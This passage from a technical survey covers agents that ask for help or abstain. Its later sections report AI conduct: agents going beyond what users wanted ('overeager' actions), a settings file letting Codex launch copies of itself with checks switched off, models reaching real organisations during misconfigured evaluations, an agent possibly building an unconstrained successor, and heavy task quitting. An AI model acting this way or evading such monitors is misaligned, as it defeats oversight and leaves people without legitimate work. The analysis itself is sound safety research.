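Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets the robot either act or delegate. If it delegates, an advisor acts, and the robot sees both the action and the result. The robot starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still holds and delegates if even one implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation.

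Sticking to one hypothesis for a whole interval solves the tunnel problem. If the robot samples the hypothesis that the tunnel leads to reward, it drives to the end by itself, as long as each step is one the advisor might take.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, it takes an optimal action with probability above some ε. Its other choices can be poor. In a world without traps, even an advisor that acts at random is sane, so a robot that always delegated could do very badly. Kosoy therefore measures regret against the best policy, not the advisor's. An earlier version of the theory required the advisor's most likely action to be the optimal one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed that requirement.

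Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a ramp. Either the ramp is a safe shortcut and the porter takes it 5 per cent of the time, or it is deadly and the porter never takes it. When the robot wants to use the ramp, it delegates to the porter. If the porter goes up once, the robot can rule out the second hypothesis. Each time the porter takes the corridor instead, the odds that the ramp is safe fall by 5 per cent. After 90 such trips, the probability that it is safe is below 1 per cent.

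The designers choose a threshold η, and the robot discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below it. With η at 1 per cent, this robot gives up on the ramp after those 90 trips. A lower threshold makes the robot less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but the bound on delegations grows roughly as 1/η.

For a planning horizon of M steps and a well-chosen η, Kosoy's bounds on regret and delegations grow as M^(3/4) and M^(1/4). With a horizon of a million steps, these terms are about 31,600 and 32. But both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With only 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, which makes the regret bound larger than the most the robot could lose.

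### Planning for the worst of the likely worlds

A list of 100 hypotheses won't include an accurate description of a hospital. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can include every environment that a computer program could describe. It also doesn't assume that the robot ever sees the same state twice.

The agent adds possible worlds to a set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It picks the policy with the best worst-case value among those worlds. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the ramp is a good shortcut worth 0.9, an 8 per cent chance that it is slow and worth 0.6, and a 2 per cent chance that it is deadly and worth 0. The corridor is worth 0.5 in every case. With β at 0.95, the robot considers only the first two worlds, so it takes the ramp, which is worth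 at least 0.6 in both. With β at 0.99, it also has to consider the deadly world, which lowers the ramp's worst case to 0, so it takes the corridor.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world and one model of its mentor at random from its beliefs. It calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world, and asks the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the second case above, the robot's own worst-case value is 0.5. If it draws a world where the shortcut is good and a model of the porter who uses it, the mentor's value is 0.9. With a margin drawn evenly between 0 and 2, the robot then has a 20 per cent chance of asking. It also asks whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

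Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent requests one action at a time, so it must ask on many steps in a row to reach the end of the tunnel. The proof shows that this will eventually happen, but if the agent has a 20 per cent chance of asking at each step, the probability of 20 requests in a row is about 1 in 100 trillion.

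The safety theorem is more useful. It concerns an event E that has never happened, such as the robot going over the edge of a stairwell. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action. Here w is the weight the agent initially gives to the true world. The number c compares this with the weight of a rigged copy, which behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and then pays nothing for ever.

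Until E happens, the two worlds produce the same observations, so the rigged copy stays c times as probable as the truth. If β is high enough to include the rigged copy, any action that triggers E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or recognise it as a danger, but the agent's models must be complex enough to detect it.

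Safety requires a β very close to 1. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, for example, reducing the chance of failure to 1 per cent takes a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that an initial period with the mentor in control would raise w considerably in practice.

An agent this pessimistic can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism. For realistic tasks, they argue informally that people very often fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real. That seems right to me as a guess, but we can't infer from it how many of those patterns an agent could exploit with a β of 0.9999999.

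### Acting where the leading models agree

An agent that only imitates its mentor doesn't need to predict rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps a set of models of its mentor and updates their probabilities each time it sees the mentor act. For each available action, it finds the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

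Suppose the robot has two leading models of which way the porter goes at a junction. One gives the ramp a probability of 10 per cent and the corridor 90 per cent, and the other gives them 30 and 70. The robot takes each route with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes up the ramp 10 per cent of the time, takes the corridor 70 per cent of the time, and asks the other 20 per cent. If a third leading model gives the ramp zero probability, the robot won't use the ramp without asking.

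A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a parameter. A smaller α includes more models, which makes the robot safer but disagreement more common. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading set is at most α/w. While it stays in, the robot is never more likely to take an action by itself than the porter would be.

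The theorem on queries limits the sum, over all time, of the cubes of the query probabilities. With A actions, the expected sum is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum is finite, so the robot must ask less and less often, but the limit on the sum is enormous. With two actions, a w of 1/1,000 and an α of 1/100,000, it would allow the robot to ask with a probability of 10 per cent on about 5 × 10^22 steps.

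The imitator did far better than this in a toy example about a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quits after seeing clear evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the usual pattern. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the travel agent an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4 per cent of the steps where a client wanted a restaurant, and no client quit. The test was easy, though, because the true model was one of the half million.

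Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which would be very unlikely with the mentor in control stay unlikely with the imitator. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because small excesses can build up over a long run. For example, if the porter would really take the ramp 10 per cent of the time, the robot above takes it 10 per cent of the time by itself and another 2 per cent by asking. With the same w and α and a million steps, the bound is informative only for events that the porter would cause with a probability below 1 in 10^16,000,000,000, which in practice means things the porter would never do.

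They name two main weaknesses. The models must include the true mentor, which is often unrealistic when the mentor is a person. Setting α well also requires estimating w, and they can offer no general guidance on how to do that.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a design that returns to maximising reward, but the agent hands control to a mentor for whole rollouts on a schedule fixed in advance. They call it Golden Handcuffs, after the pay packages that make employees reluctant to leave.

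The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying something new.

At each step t, unless a mentor is already driving, the agent does the following.

1. It calculates the highest expected value it could achieve, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor takes the step.
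2. Whatever it predicts, with probability t^(−1/3) it picks a mentor at random and hands over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value.

When L is large, even a small chance of disaster lowers the agent's expected value to the threshold of −1. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L for ever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or lower once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, for example, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough.

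Under this rule, the robot asks for safety reasons only when every option looks bad. If the ramp looks dangerous but the corridor looks fine, the best available value is still high, so the robot takes the corridor without calling anyone. It finds out that the ramp is a shortcut only if a porter goes up it during a random rollout.

Those rollouts get longer over time. With γ = 0.9, they last about 23 steps after a million steps, when rewards beyond the end of a rollout make up at most 10 per cent of the total weight, and about 35 steps after a billion, when those rewards make up about 3 per cent. The part of a mentor's strategy that the robot hasn't seen therefore matters less and less.

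Ebtekar and Cohen's capability theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it picks with a probability below ε. At each step, the shortfall is the amount by which the best mentor's expected value exceeds the agent's. Over the first T steps, the expected sum of the squared shortfalls is at most

T^(2/3) × [ln T / (4(1 − γ)) + 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) / ε² + 6(L + 1)²],

plus terms that grow more slowly, where w is again the initial weight of the true world. The number of steps with a noticeable shortfall therefore grows roughly as T^(2/3), and its share of all steps falls towards zero.

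Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this bound gives a rate, but it is uninformative for a very long time. Suppose L is 999, γ is 0.9, there is one mentor, and a program of only 100 bits describes the hospital. No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so the total over T steps can't exceed T, and the bound adds nothing until it drops below T. That takes about 2 × 10^25 steps, or about 70 quadrillion years for a robot making ten decisions a second.

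The theorem also measures the shortfall from whatever situation the agent has reached. So, like asymptotic optimality, it can't show that the robot stays out of the stairwell, and the safety theorem is needed for that.

### What the rollouts cost

The random rollouts follow a schedule, so we can work out their cost in advance. At step t, the chance of starting a rollout times its length is

t^(−1/3) × ln t / (6(1 − γ)).

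To get an upper bound for the first T steps, we replace ln t with ln T and add up t^(−1/3) over all the steps, which gives at most (3/2) × T^(2/3). The expected number of steps with a mentor in control is then at most

T^(2/3) × ln T / (4(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and T = 1,000,000, this is 10,000 × 13.8 / 0.4, or about 345,000 steps. The table shows the bound as a share of all steps for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

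| γ | Planning horizon | First million steps (28 hours) | First billion (3.2 years) | First trillion (3,200 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 35% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | No useful limit | 52% | 7% |
| 0.999 | 100 seconds | No useful limit | No useful limit | 69% |

The bound is somewhat too high because it uses the final rollout length throughout and doesn't exclude rollouts that would start while another is running. When γ is 0.9, correcting for both gives about 23 per cent of the first million steps and 4.5 per cent of the first billion.

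The planning horizon is the bigger problem. A robot that looks one second ahead can hardly plan a delivery, but for one that looks a minute ahead, the bound takes about 3.5 million years to fall to 5 per cent. Designers could have the robot choose a route every minute instead of a movement every tenth of a second. A horizon of ten steps would then cover ten minutes instead of one second, but a billion steps would take 1,900 years.

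Requests triggered by the −1 threshold come on top of this. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ).

This limit doesn't grow with time, because each time the expected disaster doesn't happen, the worlds that predicted it lose weight. With L = 999, γ = 0.9 and the 100-bit hospital, the limit is about 690,000 steps.

### Dangers with short descriptions

The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can check for. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether E has just happened, and let C be a constant that depends on the programming language. If

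L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never triggers E by its own choice until one of its mentors has done so.

The argument resembles the one for the pessimistic agent. The agent considers a world that matches the real hospital until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent gives this world more weight the shorter the description of E is. If L is large enough, any action that triggers E has an expected value of −1 or lower, so the agent avoids it or hands over to a mentor.

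The result improves on Cohen and Hutter's because it holds with certainty if its assumptions do, and because the L it requires doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is. The protection can also continue after E first occurs. If L is 1,024 times the minimum, mentors have to trigger E 37 times before the agent could.

However, each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. An L of 999 covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits, and no program that short could recognise a robot falling down the stairs from its camera images. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L has to be about 10^30, and the limit on safety requests rises to about 10^33. Raising L improves safety but allows more queries, and no value of L makes both bounds useful to a hospital.

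Some harmless moments are also easy to describe. For example, step 1,048,576 can be written as 2^20, so with a large enough L the robot would call a porter at that step even in an empty corridor.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. If some outcome takes more skill than any mentor has, the agent may be unable to reach it. They suggest using more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe.

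### What the mentors have to know

All of these results depend on mentors who don't cause catastrophes themselves. Cohen and Hutter argue that mentors, unlike overseers who block actions, don't have to recognise a danger they would never get into. For example, a porter can be a safe mentor for a robot without ever having thought about what happens when it reverses down a wet ramp with its brakes half on, as long as the porter never drives it that way.

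This reply is convincing when the porter starts from an ordinary situation. It is less convincing when the robot has been driving and hands over at an awkward moment, because a porter who always drives safely may not know how to rescue a robot that is already going too fast. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this difficulty and say researchers need to study whether mentors can stay safe when they take over in situations that other policies have created.

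The true world must also be among those the agent considers. This is a mild assumption for the Golden Handcuffs agent, because its beliefs cover every environment that a program can simulate. That breadth also means no computer can run the agent exactly. Limiting how long the programs may run would make Cohen and Hutter's version computable, but still extremely slow.

Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can stand in for the ideal calculation, and cite research suggesting that these networks succeed because they favour simple explanations, as that calculation does. Even if that is right, the safety proof requires the agent to keep assigning some probability to worlds that match all its experience and then turn disastrous. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a network do this, so designers would have to build in the pessimism and test whether it persists.

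The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop even after taking control of the original agent. The safety theorem would rule this out only if a short enough program could recognise when the agent is building a successor, and Ebtekar and Cohen list this as an open problem.

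## How many queries are acceptable in practice?

Theorems are stated in terms of the number of queries an agent makes, but a hospital also has to consider how many hours its staff spend answering them. Suppose the hospital runs 100 software agents that order supplies, move appointments and update records. Each agent takes 200 actions a day that could do harm if they were wrong. One staff member answers the agents' queries and spends two minutes on each.

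In an eight-hour shift, the reviewer can handle 480 / 2 = 240 cases. The agents take 100 × 200 = 20,000 actions, so they can ask about at most 240 / 20,000, or 1.2 per cent of them. In general, this labour limit is

(reviewers × minutes in a shift) / (minutes per case × agents × actions per agent).

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would exceed the limit even in the easiest case considered earlier, where it asked for help on about 3.2 per cent of a million steps. If the 100 agents pooled their answers, they would ask 640 questions a day, which would take 21 hours to answer. With ten dimensions, the hospital would need 45 reviewers. The HIRL estimate that overseeing one difficult video game could take a person a year came from the same kind of multiplication.

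### When one reviewer isn't enough

The labour limit depends on staffing, regardless of how dangerous the actions are. Suppose 100 of the day's 20,000 actions are dangerous, and the hospital will accept at most five of them going ahead. If the agents ask about 240 actions chosen at random, the reviewer will see about one of the dangerous ones.

The agents therefore have to rank their actions by risk. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would see all 100 dangerous actions in under three and a half hours. The imaginary alarm from the earlier table is more realistic. At its cautious setting of 0.2, it catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions but also flags about 40 per cent of harmless ones. That barely meets the hospital's target, and it produces about 8,000 questions a day, so the hospital would need 34 people to supervise 100 agents. At a setting of 0.5, nine reviewers could answer all the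 questions, but 20 dangerous actions would go ahead every day. More reviewers wouldn't catch those 20, because the agents would never ask about them.

For one reviewer to see 95 of the dangers, the alarm could flag only 0.7 per cent of harmless actions, or 145 a day. An automated oracle that checks each flag before a person does could also help. It would have to clear about 98 per cent of the false alarms, and any real dangers it cleared would count against the target. If it cleared a tenth of them, about 15 would go ahead each day instead of five.

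If the hospital had only the original alarm and one reviewer, it could safely run about three agents.

### What coding agents stop for

Most of the evidence about real agents comes from coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before acting, while about 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

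The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If the hospital's agents were similar, they would take 160 irreversible actions a day, and one reviewer could check them all. This makes "ask before anything you can't undo" a promising rule. But a language model classified each action in isolation, so it could easily have missed a harmless-looking step that became irreversible in context.

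An agent may also ask less if asking costs it something. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a text game for two agents. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a cost k to find out which option is unsafe for its partner and pass on a warning. In one version, a warning always leads to a team success worth 1, and the agent receives a share α of this. An agent that cares only about its own reward should ask when

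α > 0.35 + k.

With half the credit and a query cost of 0.2, the agent would gain 0.5 and lose 0.55 by asking, so it wouldn't ask, even though asking would make the team better off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like this, never asking just below the boundary and always asking just above it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 asked in 98 per cent of the cases where asking reduced its own reward. But when it played the whole game with a real partner, it asked only 56 per cent of the time with a query cost of zero and 6 per cent with a query cost of 0.15.

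A hospital that penalizes its agents for queries, to protect the reviewer's time, should make sure that the agents' reward also counts harm to people other than the reviewer. It would still have to test what the agents do.

### How carefully people approve

Until recently, Claude Code asked its users to approve most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39 per cent of them, which suggests that people check a plan more carefully than one of a long series of commands.

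Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. At some point, Anthropic replaced the request on the screen with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers didn't know that the study was about whether they would approve it. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

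If the hospital's reviewer did no better, catching 17 per cent of dangers in the first 50 cases of the day and 5 per cent in the other 190, the average would be 7.5 per cent. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each case should do better than somebody clicking through requests, and people may be more careful with their own files than in an artificial environment. Still, the labour limit reflects only how many cases a person can review, and the calculation above assumed that the reviewer recognised every danger.

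Many users stop reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That seems a sensible way to supervise edits to a draft, but interrupting the agent won't help if it has already sent an email to the wrong patient.

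OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes users who gave blanket permission for commands beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off.

### Letting another model review

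Both companies now offer a second language model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one in March 2026, and the company made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April.

Neither system reviews every action. Codex runs most commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where they can't reach the internet or change files elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval to leave it. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so only three reached the user. If each review took two minutes, a person would have needed 24 hours to review all 720 actions, but only six minutes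 to review the last three.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar sorting process. Read-only actions go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project, which the user can reverse later. A fast filter either allows or flags each remaining action, and the model reasons through the flagged ones before deciding.

Adding this second look saves a lot of labour but misses more dangers. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of "overeager" ones, where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With the second look, the system blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of overeager ones. On the hospital's 20,000 actions, the fast filter alone would raise about 1,700 false alarms, or 57 hours of work if people had to check them. Adding the second look would reduce the false alarms to about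 80.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The tests differ too much to show which company's reviewer is better. The 83 per cent figure also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 91 per cent. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some code doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite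 the code's history.

In Anthropic's experiment, using both a person and a model would have caught few more dangers than using the model alone. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share of dangers caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people and the model had made independent mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. Apparently, the commands that the model missed were also harder for people.

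The companies selling these reviewers ran most of the tests, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so large that an automated reviewer probably does beat a distracted person. That doesn't make it reliable enough for actions that could be catastrophic. The programmer Simon Willison notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, though he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

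### Trying the command somewhere else

An agent can also simulate a command to find out what it would do. ToolEmu, an early system for this that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to imitate the tools. If an agent asks to transfer money, the emulator generates a plausible reply from the banking tool's description, without involving a real bank. Another model then scores the whole run for safety and helpfulness. An adversarial version of the emulator generates situations where the agent is likely to go wrong. ToolEmu's benchmark has 144 tasks and 36 sets of tools, including some for patient records, door locks and traffic control.

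Developers use ToolEmu to test agents before release, but an agent could rehearse a single decision in the same way. A rehearsal with ten steps would take about 21 calls to a language model: ten for the agent, ten for the emulator and one for the score. If failures happened by chance, ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 299 clean rehearsals, or about 6,300 calls. The emulator's output is also only a guess about any facts it wasn't given. For example, it can show that deleting a folder would be bad if other people were using it, but not whether they are.

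A model trained on recordings of computer use can instead predict the next screen, so the agent could compare the predicted results of several clicks before choosing one. With five possible clicks and three steps of prediction for each, this takes 15 predictions per action, or 155 if the agent considers five options again at every step. Prediction errors compound from step to step, as they do in a robot's simulator.

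A *dry run* avoids much of this guesswork. The real program reports what a command would do without doing it, for example by listing the files it would delete. This usually takes one ordinary command and no language model. The list is as accurate as the program that produced it, but it may not show that another department needs one of the files, and it may be out of date if somebody adds a file before the real command runs.

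Automated reviewers can use similar checks. Anthropic says that auto mode's reviewer receives information about which changes are unsaved before a command that could discard them, and that it checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These checks need few resources and provide information that simulated behaviour could not.

The most faithful test is to run the command on a full copy of the real system, but this is safe only if the copy can't affect the original or anything else outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

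More testing can increase this risk. Suppose each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting something real. In the earlier example, ruling out a failure rate of 0.0001 took about 30,000 clean rollouts. With that many runs, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one affects something real. The hospital should therefore establish that its test system is isolated before it lets an agent try anything there that it wouldn't allow on the real system.

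### Acting only when every plausible world is safe

An agent that can run such checks must still decide which to run and when it knows enough to act. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that rely on stored memories, which may be out of date or planted by an attacker. The agent lists several possible explanations of the evidence, called *worlds*, and acts only if the action is safe in every world that remains plausible.

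In a simplified version of their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and then email a colleague. The agent remembers the folder and the address, but both memories are old.

| Possible world | Deleting the folder | Sending the email |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories are correct | Safe | Safe |
| People now use the folder for shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| The address is wrong | Safe | Unsafe |

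The agent can't do either task while all three worlds remain plausible, even if the first is by far the most likely. SafeCommit then looks for a *probe*, a check that takes little effort and has few side effects, such as a dry run or a question to the user. It prioritizes probes that rule out the worlds that block an action. Here, the agent might check who owns the folder. Asking the user "Are you sure?" would be less useful, because the user may not know that the folder has changed.

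The full procedure is as follows.

1. The agent lists possible worlds and removes any that contradict firm evidence.
2. It scores how badly each remaining world fits the evidence, and drops those above a threshold. Designers set the threshold from past cases by conformal prediction, as in KnowNo.
3. If some action is safe in every remaining world, the agent takes it.
4. Otherwise, it runs the most useful probe for its cost and starts again.
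5. If no probe is worth running or the budget runs out, it waits, asks a person or gives up.

Suppose the agent fails to list the true world with probability β, and the threshold wrongly drops it with probability at most α. The agent then takes an unsafe action with probability at most α + β, because any action it takes while the true world is on the list must be safe in that world. Designers can control α by collecting more past cases, but this doesn't reduce β. For example, an agent that never considers that the folder might be shared will delete it without asking.

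Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simple simulator with three actions and three to six possible worlds per case. With α at 5 per cent, an agent that acted on the most likely world acted unsafely in 41.2 per cent of cases. SafeCommit without probes reduced this to 2.5 per cent, but it fell back on waiting or asking in 52.8 per cent of cases. One probe cut that fallback rate to 2.4 per cent and two cut it to zero, while the rate of unsafe actions stayed at about 2.6 per cent. When the simulator omitted the true world from the possible worlds 10 per cent of the time, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1 per cent.

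Without probes, the hospital's reviewer would have to handle about half of all doubtful cases, while a couple of automatic probes might settle nearly all of them. But the simulator's probes always gave correct answers, and the researchers had already specified which actions were safe in each world. They present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works, not as evidence about real agents.

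The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If an agent makes 20 decisions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being unsafe, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is unsafe. To keep that chance within 5 per cent, designers could allow 0.25 per cent for each decision, but they would need at least 399 past cases for calibration. SafeCommit still sets a threshold with fewer cases, but that threshold doesn't guarantee the chosen α.

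### When nobody answers

When an agent needs a person, it may have to wait. The labour limit of 1.2 per cent holds only if a new question arrives just as the reviewer finishes the previous one. If questions arrive at random, a queue builds up. With 228 questions a day, the reviewer is busy 95 per cent of the time, and a question waits about 19 minutes on average before the reviewer starts on it. With 192 a day, the average wait is about four minutes. A hospital that needs quick answers should therefore plan for agents to query less than 1 per cent of their actions.

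While an agent waits for an answer, it can work on something else or run more checks, as long as it hasn't stopped at a dangerous point. For example, an agent rescheduling a patient's appointment should ask before it cancels the old one, so that the patient isn't left without an appointment during a 19-minute wait. When the answer arrives, the agent should check that nothing important has changed, because permission to delete an empty folder no longer applies once somebody has put files in it.

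A mentor may not always be available, for example at night. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that never has a mentor but can always abstain. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy it learned earlier. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that the policy works in familiar situations, and that the reward can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between situations.

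Caution is provably necessary but can't always succeed. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent faces much the same dilemma as in Heaven or Hell, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. It divides the area inside into small regions and tries the policy in each until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful. Suppose the average reward in one region is −3, the margin of error is 2, and the reward can vary by 0.5 within the region. Even the most favourable estimate, −3 + 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, is negative, so the agent permanently stops acting there.

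For a run of T steps, the boundary lies at a distance of ln T. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and described by n numbers, the expected regret grows at most as

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

ignoring constants. The last term is the cost of abstaining in unfamiliar situations. Both terms are sublinear, but an agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. With one dimension, the first term doesn't fall below T until about 25 million steps. With two dimensions, it takes about 10^20.

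This agent still learns by making mistakes, so the method suits tasks where a small departure from familiar conditions can cause only a small loss. Driving near a stairwell isn't such a task, though ordering linen might be. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is completely irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss.

A language-model agent can abstain by quitting a task. Bonagiri and colleagues compared three sets of instructions on ToolEmu's 144 tasks, using 12 models available in 2025. One set didn't mention quitting. Another told the agent that it could quit at any time. The strictest told it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its options or needed more information to act safely, unless it had a definitely safe option or could safely find out more.

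In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the first set of instructions, the agent sent everything to the first address. When told it could quit, it noticed the problem but sent the money anyway. Under the strictest instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Across all 12 models, permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17 on the 0-to-3 scale, while the strictest instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect of the strictest instructions differed widely between models. Safety rose by 0.64 for the six proprietary models and by about 0.15 for the six open-weight ones, which mostly quit very little. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the proprietary models and rose slightly for the open-weight ones. The models that became much safer therefore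 lost more helpfulness than the overall average, though for most of them the gain in safety still seems worth the loss.

All the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the study can't show how often these agents would quit ordinary work for no good reason. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and did all the scoring, and it may have missed some of the stronger agents' mistakes.

For a hospital, the number of tasks an agent abandons also matters, because somebody has to finish them. Under the strictest instructions, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had a safety score of 2.22 and quit 72 per cent of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.11 and quit 12 per cent. If the hospital had 400 tasks this ambiguous every day, Claude 4 Sonnet would hand back about 289, more than one reviewer can handle. GPT-5, which was almost as safe, would hand back about 47.
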